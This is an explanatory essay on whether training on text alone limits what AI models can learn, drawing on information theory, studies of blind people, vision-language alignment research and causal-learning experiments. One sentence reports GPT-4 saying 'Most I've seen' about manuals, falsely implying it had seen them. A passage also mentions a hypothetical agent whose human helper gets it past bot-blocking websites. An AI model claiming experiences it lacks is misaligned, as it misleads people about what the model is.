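The two numbers can differ so much because they measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, while small differences in how hard the key is pressed are noise. But for the child with the water jug, most of the skill is in how hard she grips and how fast she tilts. Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing because nobody can say exactly what the correct outcome is. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that they had also left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from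 a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument about conscious tasks and memories convincing.

Zheng and Meister extend their estimate to learning. Someone who memorised at a champion's rate day and night for a hundred years would store less than 4 gigabytes. They answer the objection that the brain may also learn from what people never consciously notice by pointing to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems partly rewired themselves to suit. Edges in an ordinary environment span the full 180 degrees of orientation, but these kittens saw a range of about 40 degrees, even though they could tilt their heads. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the brain absorbed this change completely, it learned only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. They admit that unconscious experience could shape the brain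 in some richer way, but they know of no convincing proposal for how.

The kitten calculation measures how much information the brain keeps, which can be much less than the amount it had to take in. Estimating how often a bent coin lands heads, to within about one percentage point, takes around 2,500 tosses, but the answer fits into 7 bits. Similarly, a child may receive gigabytes of sensation while practising with a full jug and keep only a few bits about how far to tilt it. So 72 megabytes is a poor estimate of how much experience a child needs, and it isn't a firm limit on what she learns.

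The estimate weakens one part of Browning and LeCun's argument, their description of language as a very low-bandwidth channel. Language is slow compared with the optic nerve, but Zheng and Meister put listening to English at about 13 bits a second, slightly faster than the champion studies his cube. When people take something in deliberately, words are about as fast as looking. And if a child needed only 72 megabytes, a shortage of text could not be holding language models back, because they are trained on far more than that. The question would then be how the child learns from so little. Part of the answer may lie in her genes, although Zheng and Meister calculate that the whole human genome could supply at most 0.8 gigabytes.

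### What more training cannot add

The soundest part of the case against text is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that doesn't depend on any of these estimates.

Let W be some fact about the world, T the text that a model trains on, and M the trained model. The mutual information I(W; T) is the number of bits by which reading T reduces uncertainty about W. If the model learns about W only through T, then

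I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T).

The proof is short. The information that T and M together give about W is the same whichever one comes first:

I(W; T) + I(W; M | T) = I(W; M) + I(W; T | M).

The second term on the left is the information about W that M adds to T. It is zero because training uses nothing that depends on W except T. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; M) cannot exceed I(W; T).

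A sticking kitchen drawer may catch near the front or the back, on the left runner or the right, and may come free with a lift or a push down. If these eight possibilities are equally likely, someone who knows nothing about the drawer is missing 3 bits of information. The owner writes a note that says, "It catches on the left, near the back." She always lifts as she pulls but has never noticed that she does, so the note contains only 2 of the 3 bits. A model that knows the drawer only from the note can do no better than guess at random between lifting and pushing down. A larger network or more training on the same note won't help, but a person can learn the third bit by pulling the handle once.

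This doesn't establish which tasks need the third bit. A model that has to say which runner to wax already knows enough. If it had to open the drawer at the first pull, it would fail half the time, but with two tries it would always succeed. A visitor who has never touched the drawer lacks the same bit, and nobody thinks she is less generally intelligent for it. Her skill at feeling how a drawer resists and adjusting her pull works on most drawers. So the important question is how much of this widely useful knowledge text conveys. We have reason to expect quite a lot, since millions of people have met the same problems and some of them wrote about it. We should also expect gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows how to do by hand.

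T also stands for everything the model has read. If a carpentry manual mentions that drawers that catch near the back nearly always need to be lifted, the model can correctly guess that this drawer does too, even though its owner never noticed. The inequality also doesn't limit what a model can work out. The theorems of geometry contain no information beyond the axioms, yet people took centuries to find many of them. A model trained on text could likewise reach conclusions that nobody has written down.

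The limit also changes when a model gets information from sources other than its training text. One source is the network's design, because the people who chose it knew things about the world. Most current models also get information from images or the results of running programs, so the inequality in this form does not cover them. Even text could carry the third bit if someone fitted a force sensor to the handle and printed its readings as digits. Browning and LeCun's claim is therefore well supported for the text that people have actually written, but the inequality doesn't set an absolute limit on what text could convey.

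### Can assertions alone fix meaning?

Even when a text contains enough information, a learner may have no way to extract it. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nobody can learn meaning from text alone. One of their examples was a learner that reads huge amounts of code but never sees it run. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalized this example mathematically.

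They began with a common objection to it. Programmers put tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" in their code, and they mostly write tests that pass, so a reader can learn which expressions have the same value. English sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar information, provided that people mostly write what is true.

Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner more help than any real one gets. It can pick two expressions and a context, query whether the two have the same value there, and always receive a true answer. After finitely many queries about an expression, it must give that expression a code. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine without error from two codes and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

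The first theorem is that this works for any strongly transparent language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Simple arithmetic is an example. To encode 2+6, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2+6. The first match is 8, and its position in the list becomes the code. The search for 4+4 also stops at 8, so the two expressions get the same code. Every search ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

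The second theorem concerns a family of languages without this property. Each has a hidden number M, which may be infinite, and a function that returns "True" if a given number n is less than M. The learner has to decide whether the function returns "True" for every n. Suppose it has asked about every n up to a million and always got "True". Then M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the next answer would be "False". However many "True" answers the learner gets before it stops, it can't rule out a larger, finite M, so no method works for the whole family.

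This ceiling is absolute but narrow, because it holds only if n is unlimited. If n never exceeded a trillion, the learner could find where the answers change in about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range, a shortcut that Merrill and colleagues point out. The ceiling also applies to more than reading. A learner who ran the programs and watched the output would get the same yes or no for each n, and so would face the same limit. Similarly, a child who has seen a thousand objects fall can't rule out that the next one will float.

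The first theorem does not cover English, because "it" and "the dog" refer to different things in different contexts. The second theorem does not settle the matter, because Merrill and colleagues proved nothing about natural languages. They expect that the extra complexity of natural languages would, if anything, make meaning harder to learn. The meaning of words like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Authors also disagree, and if two expressions count as equal in a corpus whenever any one author believes they are, even infinitely many answers about which expressions are equal can fail to determine the meaning. Real text also covers only the questions that somebody happened to write about, and it includes fiction and lies.

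On the other hand, no human speaker meets the standard of never making a mistake, and Merrill and colleagues suggest a looser, probabilistic version as future work. In another respect, the standard is undemanding. A learner that meets it can identify 2+6 and 4+4 as equal but need not connect either expression with eight objects, so it could be in the same position as Harnad's reader with the Chinese dictionary.

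*Provable Limitations* is about ideal learners. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) followed it with experiments on neural networks modelled on GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two language models from 2019. The researchers trained the networks only on expressions in a simple logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the networks learned to work out the expressions' values and compare them consistently. When the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same, this ability dropped substantially. Context-dependent meaning is evidently harder to learn from text, but the experiments covered only one generation of networks, so they don't show whether larger ones with more text would make up the difference.

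## How much about colour, space and the body can be learned from words alone?

People blind from birth learn about colour from what others say and write, and from what they work out themselves. They are the nearest human equivalent of a text-only model, though not a very close one, because they can also touch, hear and move.

### What people born blind know

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both animals in the same pile. They then compared the groups using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both groups rank the pairs in the same order of similarity and 0 if the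 two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

The low figure for colour is odd because colour is the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in a word or two, and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should know colours best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not what colour it is.

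The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Over half said that sharks have scales, as fish do. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, and most sighted participants said "skin". Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind people chose the giraffe, which is not a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Blind people also knew less about fine distinctions. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

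John Locke suggested another explanation in the seventeenth century. Blind people know shapes by touch, so a description of a shape recalls something familiar to them, but a description of a colour does not. Kim and colleagues could not fully rule this out, and a later experiment gives it some support. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people asked to act out words used fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects people don't handle, but not for objects people do handle. If Locke was right, a text-only model should have as much trouble with shapes as blind people have with colours, because it has never touched anything.

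*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) notes that only about half of the blind participants in earlier work said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white. Large text-trained models are more accurate than this would suggest. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink. Smaller models sometimes label bananas green, because writers tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Browning and LeCun expected this kind of gap, but larger models mostly overcome it. What blind people don't know about animal colours is a poor guide to what text contains, because they hear far less language than a model reads and have less reason to memorise such colours.

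Hauptman and colleagues also tested knowledge that people seldom state outright, by asking 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Individual blind people's estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of individual people, blind or sighted. All three gave higher estimates for objects whose colours help them serve their purpose. Blind participants explained, for example, that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals with the words "Most I've seen", which falsely implied that it had seen manuals.

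Sighted people learn about colour by looking, in addition to what they learn from language. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) found that some brain regions support colour knowledge only in sighted people, while a region in the left temporal lobe supports it in both blind and sighted people. *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023) places the knowledge that depends on sight in the posterior fusiform gyrus, towards the back of the brain.

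Without that second store, people can still know a fact about colour but make less use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in an earlier experiment named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups. Learned associations can also be weaker. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people who went blind early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

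### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Psychologists have built up large collections of ratings in which people say, for example, how strongly they experience a given thing by touch, or through an action of the foot or leg. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave the same instructions to GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, for 4,442 words and 18 kinds of rating. A journal version followed in 2025. These are some of the rank correlations with the average human rating:

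| Kind of rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and visualisation (median of 7) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median of 11) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easily the word calls up a picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models matched people well on whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant (above 0.90) and much less well on what the body does. Because people's ratings differ too, Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of each model with single human raters. GPT-4 agreed with a person about as closely as two people agree with each other on sight, touch, taste, internal bodily sensations and actions of the hand or arm. It fell short on hearing, smell and actions of every other part of the body.

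Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's improvement to training on images, because it improved most on the ratings most closely related to sight. They acknowledge that little is publicly known about how the two models differ. It is uncertain whether GPT-4 was trained on images at all, since Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. Image training is also not enough by itself. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model that accepts pictures. It did worst on sight, where its correlation with human ratings was −0.08.

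Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by training it further on 2,358 English words with their human ratings, and evaluated it on 1,572 words. After fine-tuning, the correlation was above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and body parts, and the lowest was 0.56, for taste. Dutch ratings also helped the model rate English words, and a model fine-tuned only on Dutch ratings of the senses became better at rating movement.

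The list gave ratings for only 2,358 words, so to rate other words the model must have drawn on what it had already learned, mostly from text and perhaps partly from images. Much of the original gap was therefore a failure to turn that knowledge into ratings. But the improvement was narrow. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge, its ratings did not improve for five of the eleven senses and body parts.

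These ratings also measure knowledge about bodies, not the ability to use one. After fine-tuning, the model rated "shouter" much as people do, with high scores for hearing and the mouth, but that knowledge would not help it perform physical actions such as shouting or, even less, pouring water from a jug.

### What comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might answer with a painting, a concert and a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and word associations. The researchers then checked whether the nouns that led people to mention, say, emotions also led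 the models to mention them.

The models' answers mostly did not match people's. The correlation, averaged over the four categories, was at most 0.38, and it was 0.30 for GPT-5.4. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did not do reliably better. A second experiment, with other words and categories, found almost the same maximum correlation (0.37).

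Chlapanis and colleagues compare these figures with a human ceiling of 0.97 in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second. These ceilings make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because they estimate how well the averages of two groups of people would agree, and averaging removes individual quirks. One person's lists would agree less well with the average, and ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people.

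The gap is still large, but lack of knowledge is not the main cause, because the models had information that they did not mention unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour and touch. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling, and larger models did better. In two smaller models, the researchers found internal features that tracked categories like "social" and "sensorimotor". Strengthening one of these features made the model mention more properties of that kind.

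Image input did not close the gap on the listing task, which suggests that a lack of senses is not the cause. The task also has no right answers. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of "law" before any feeling is not less intelligent for it. The result matters more for psychologists who want to use models as stand-ins for people than for the question of a ceiling.

### Text that prepares a model for vision

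Text-only models can write programs that draw objects and whole scenes. Researchers have trained vision networks on these drawings, and the networks then worked on real photographs. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite this as one sign that text teaches something about the visual world, and investigate which text does so.

The researchers trained language models on text alone and then added a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network learned from a million captioned pictures to convert those numbers into a form the language model could use. The whole system then trained on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of which included images. In the main comparisons, every model had the same visual training, so differences in how well they performed on visual tasks had to come from the text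 they had trained on.

Sixteen of the models each read 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, food or computer code. The models that did best on tests of counting objects and judging spatial arrangements had read either code, mathematics or academic writing, or texts on food or the arts, which contain many descriptions of how things look.

Han and colleagues then varied the proportions of reasoning text and visual description. Visual scores kept improving as the share of reasoning text increased, until it reached about 75 per cent. Adding descriptions of how things look helped at first but soon made little difference. The best mixture was about 60 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent visual description. The evidence for that exact mixture is weak, because all the mixtures scored between 30.7 and 32.7 per cent and each was apparently trained only once. A more secure, and surprising,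 finding is that beyond a modest amount of description, training on proofs and programs improves a model's visual performance more than training on further descriptions.

This makes sense if the visual tests measure two abilities. Han and colleagues sorted their tests into four groups, two that depend mainly on perceiving what is in the picture and two that depend mainly on reasoning about it. Across 105 models, scores on the two perception groups had a correlation of 0.37, and scores on the two reasoning groups had a correlation of 0.33. Perception scores had almost no correlation with reasoning scores.

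In one further check, replacing the vision encoder with either of two others left the benefit of reasoning text almost unchanged but made results on the perception tests erratic. In another, removing perception examples from the visual training lowered the perception scores most, while removing reasoning examples had only modest effects. The second check is a little unfair because there were three times as many perception examples to remove.

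Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some questions about images from the wording alone, so some apparent visual reasoning may be guessing. But if their account is broadly right, a model can learn from text how to reason about a scene, and mainly needs pictures to learn what is in it. The objection that text leaves things out would then apply much more to perception than to spatial reasoning.

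### Do vision and language converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a reason why text might prepare a model for vision. Pictures and sentences both come from the same world, so networks trained on either should arrive at the same internal representation of it as they grow and train on more data. Huh's group called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. If it were fully true, training on text would not in itself limit what a model could learn.

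Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain how Huh's group measured convergence. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For picture i, let Aᵢ be the ten pictures that the vision model places nearest to it, and let Bᵢ be the ten pictures whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share that the two sets have in common,

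sᵢ = |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / 10,

averaged over all the pictures. For one vision model trained without text and one text-only language model, Koepke and colleagues got 0.135. On average, then, about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, where chance would give 0.1. Huh's group had found that stronger language models scored higher.

Koepke and colleagues argue that a collection of only 1,024 pictures can reveal only a coarse resemblance. The nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. Among millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million pictures, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell to 0.008. That is still about 12,000 times what chance would give, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores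 between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but differ on the details.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the analysis to recent language models, covering 55 in all. As scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose, alignment with vision levelled off. Longer captions improved alignment only up to 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the alignment between two vision models.

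Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were the problem, because Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of the picture. They compared 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test with the models' alignment with vision. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. So the trend does continue in newer models when the captions are informative.

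The two results are compatible. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so they too measured coarse resemblance. They also found that alignment between vision and language models was above 0.3 with good captions, but still far below the figure of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

None of this sets a ceiling on what a text-trained model can do. A language model that groups cars by make may still have information about the angle of the photograph but not use it to decide which captions are alike. The alignment score is also a poor measure of usefulness. CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were built to match pictures with captions, scored lower than some pairs of models that had trained separately, and alignment showed no significant relation to scores on a mathematics test. If alignment has levelled off, the strong form of the hypothesis is doubtful, and we should not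 expect a text-only model to reconstruct everything a vision model represents, though a task may not require all of it.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, make a stronger claim, that no linear map can align vision and language, whatever the size of the models. Their argument uses analogies. In a language model, the vectors (lists of numbers) for words roughly satisfy

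king − queen = man − woman.

An analogy can be written as an equation between concept vectors, and a linear map preserves such equations. So if an analogy holds for text vectors but fails for image vectors, no linear map can turn each concept's text vector into its image vector. Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures of 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. Text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, and vision models less than 45 per cent.

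This is weak evidence for a ceiling on text. The test included the analogy "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", which is hard to show in photographs, so in this case pictures lack something that text supplies. The argument also rules out only an exact linear map from text to images. A language model with a vision encoder needs a map from images to text, which can exist even when the images lack the analogy.

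Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist at any scale because it comes from the data. For example, the word "green" in a caption does not specify the shade.

They also connected vision models to language models and trained the combination on captioned pictures, but removed every example of certain concepts, such as pizza or umbrellas. The vision model could already recognise an umbrella, and the language model already had the word. If the two had shared a representation, the combined system should have named umbrellas anyway. A small system named the missing concepts in 1.2 per cent of test pictures, compared with 84 per cent when the training had included them. A system about 30 times larger managed 21.5 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent. The larger system also differed in design, so the improvement may not be due to scale.

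A model can therefore learn a great deal about umbrellas from text and still need examples that connect the word with the sight. People are in a similar position. In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes he knew by touch. Gideoni and colleagues cite a study in which people who gained sight could not do this at first but could within days. Han and colleagues' models took about three million examples with images to make a comparable connection, which is slow by human standards but does not amount to an absolute ceiling.

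## Does a learner have to act in the world, or is reading about it enough?

Even a model trained on pictures as well as text receives only what other people have collected, whereas the child with the jug makes things happen by tilting it.

### Two kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that they spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely while a mechanism carried the other along a matching path, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a real shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, but those that had been carried showed no sign of telling them apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to learn to guide their movements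 by sight.

*Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of this research, also describes a follow-up led by Hein in 1970. Each kitten saw with one eye while walking and with the other while riding. It later passed the cliff test when using the eye it had walked with but failed with the other, so a general reluctance to move could not explain the failure.

Other researchers found the carousel result hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riding kittens had paid less attention. They gave kittens that could not walk something interesting to do, such as watching toy cars race or driving a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to did not. Inattention could also explain the 1970 result, because the second eye saw only during the rides. Psychologists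 had by then largely concluded that moving oneself helps but is not essential. The reviewers, however, hold that activity is essential, partly because they count directing one's attention as activity.

If the riding kittens failed because they weren't paying attention, their failure tells us little about neural networks. A training program adjusts the network after every prediction, even when the text is dull.

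Another of Held's experiments casts more doubt on whether practice on a computer can replace practice in the world. People wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways adapted when they walked around, but not when they steered themselves in a wheelchair. They were acting in both cases, but they apparently learned what they needed only by walking. Several later studies of this general kind found no difference between active and passive movement, so the result is not secure.

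### What watching cannot settle

There is also a mathematical reason to think that action matters. Suppose a visitor to a workshop checks 100 times whether a pump and a fan are running:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 45 | 5 |
| Pump off | 5 | 45 |

Perhaps the pump controls the fan. The pump runs half the time, and the fan matches it 90 per cent of the time. Or perhaps the fan controls the pump, with the same percentages. Both arrangements predict exactly this table, so no number of further observations of this kind can tell them apart.

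Switching the pump on by hand can. If the pump controls the fan, the fan will run 90 per cent of the time. If the fan controls the pump, forcing the pump on has no effect on the fan, which will run 50 per cent of the time. Suppose the visitor tries this ten times and the fan runs nine times. That result is about 40 times likelier if the pump is in control:

(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40.

Observation sometimes reveals causes. If the pump always started a second before the fan, that would be good evidence that the fan doesn't control the pump, though a hidden timer might start both. But in general, the same observations can fit several causal arrangements.

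Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, concluded that systems which learn only from observed data cannot reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, dispute how far this applies to language models. Text contains many reports of interventions. If the workshop's log contains the line "switched the pump on by hand, fan started", someone who reads it learns the result of an experiment. Likewise, the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper.

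This reply covers only experiments that someone has run and written up. To learn about a pump that nobody has tested, a reader needs to know how to run the experiment.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues investigated whether a learner could learn to work out cause and effect without acting during its training. They simulated systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others. The pattern of influences changed every round. An expert program set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate the expert's choices.

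In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in rounds where D was the main influence on E. It tested the variables, found the new link and used it, with results close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than simple rules did, including rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, it learned to test only the five marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of five in training.

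The researchers gave a related task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token. It had to choose the odd one out among objects described in words. The feature that mattered could be colour, shape or texture, and the model could alter objects to find out which. Its prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could still identify when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

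Explanations helped even when the observations were ambiguous. In another experiment, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the scenes did not show which feature earned the reward. Networks that were also trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects.

This is good evidence that a system can learn how to discover causes without acting during training. The evidence is limited because the simulated systems were tiny and their expert demonstrated a well-designed experiment every time, which most text doesn't do. Lampinen and colleagues also expect models that act during training to develop more reliable strategies. A system still has to act when it encounters a new pump, since watching was not enough at that stage in a follow-up experiment.

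### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have a world model, whatever its design or training. Critics often say that language models lack one.

Their proof shows how to work out what an agent knows from its choices. Suppose that pressing a switch starts a fan with probability p. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals for n presses, either that the fan starts at most k times or that it starts more than k times. A competent agent will choose the likelier one, so as k rises, its choice changes from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = np. If there are 100 presses and the choice changes at about k = 90, p must be about 0.9. Since anyone can recover p from the agent's choices, the agent must contain that information.

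Richens and colleagues also showed how accurate the recovered model must be. Let n now be the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.045. For n = 10,000 it is about 0.0045, so longer plans require a more accurate model. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a partial world model from such an agent's choices, however good the agent is.

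The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random. A kitchen does not fit these assumptions well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

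The result supports LeCun's view that general intelligence needs a world model, but not his view that training on text cannot produce one, because the result applies however the agent acquired its model. Success in one environment also does not show that an agent has a model of another. For example, an agent that reliably edits files must contain a model of how files behave, but it may have no model of how jugs behave.

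Even a perfect agent of this kind does not need to know whether the pump controls the fan if its actions always affect both together. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent would have to know this to cope with changes in the environment, such as somebody disconnecting the pump.

### Does the interaction have to be physical?

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks AI research should start from interaction with the world. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), he argues that a general intelligence must be able to do things like repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. He expects that joining separate models of text, images and action will fail to produce AGI, at least in the near term. He would rather build one system that perceives and acts, and let specialised ways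 of handling words or pictures develop from that.

Spiegel's conclusion partly depends on counting physical tasks as part of general intelligence, but a paralysed mechanic who cannot repair a car may still know exactly what is wrong with it. His stronger argument is that text mostly contains concepts people have already formed, so a model can learn to use them without learning how to form new ones. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest a partial answer, because text also contains some records of how people found things out.

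In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, give a different reason for interaction. They argue that imitating people is unlikely to take AI far beyond what people know. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and people needed experiments to get past such ideas. Human scoring has a similar limit, because a person may fail to recognise a good idea and give it a low score. Silver and Sutton expect the data from AI systems' own experience to eventually far exceed the human data they train on.

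One of their examples is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs. The checker supplied no facts about the physical world, but its reliable scores were enough for AlphaProof to find solutions to new problems. Experience in this sense does not require a body. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to do without pre-training altogether, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Huang and Lin, whose firm is investing in the company.

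Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having motivation, predicting well, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict well without it. They think the other three require an environment that responds consistently to what the system does, but that a digital one is enough. They accept that physical intuition may need a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. Spiegel's definition does require it, so no experiment could fully settle their disagreement.

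The online agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine also has a human helper, who gets it past websites that block bots and transfers money for it. The agent supplies all the ideas, and the helper does whatever requires a body. This does not make the agent unintelligent, since managers also get things done through other people, but it does depend on somebody else's physical skill.

### Practice inside a computer

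A model that writes code can change one line, run the program and check which tests now fail, then change the line back and run the tests again. This is the same kind of experiment as switching on the pump, and a computer can repeat it thousands of times. A model that operates a computer through the screen also gets feedback on what its clicks do. Reinforcement learning in these settings lets a model learn from real interventions, so the complaint that models only observe no longer holds for the digital world.

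Most of these environments are easier to learn in than a kitchen. Most software waits while the model computes its next action, and a program can restart from exactly the same state. In a kitchen, a jug keeps tipping while the model computes, and nobody can put spilled water back exactly as it was. Tests also give a clear result, which many jobs lack. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered many games but did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. They hope agents will learn from real-world measurements such as exam results, heart rates or the strength of a material.

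Practice on code also doesn't directly teach a model about weight or friction. A model learns about the causes of physical events mainly from descriptions and pictures, so it may have learned what other people's experiments showed without being able to run its own. Only tests can show whether spatial skills learned on a screen carry over to physical settings.

Developers can give agents more practice by simulating environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how digital environments will respond to an agent's actions, so that it can substitute for those environments. But an experiment on a simulator only shows how the simulator behaves. If the simulator wrongly has the fan controlling the pump, switching on the simulated pump repeatedly will only make an agent more certain of the wrong answer.

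### Learning after release

A child keeps learning to pour for years, but a language model's training ends before most people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Language models are not continuous in time in the sense that their weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same after the freeze, however many conversations they have.

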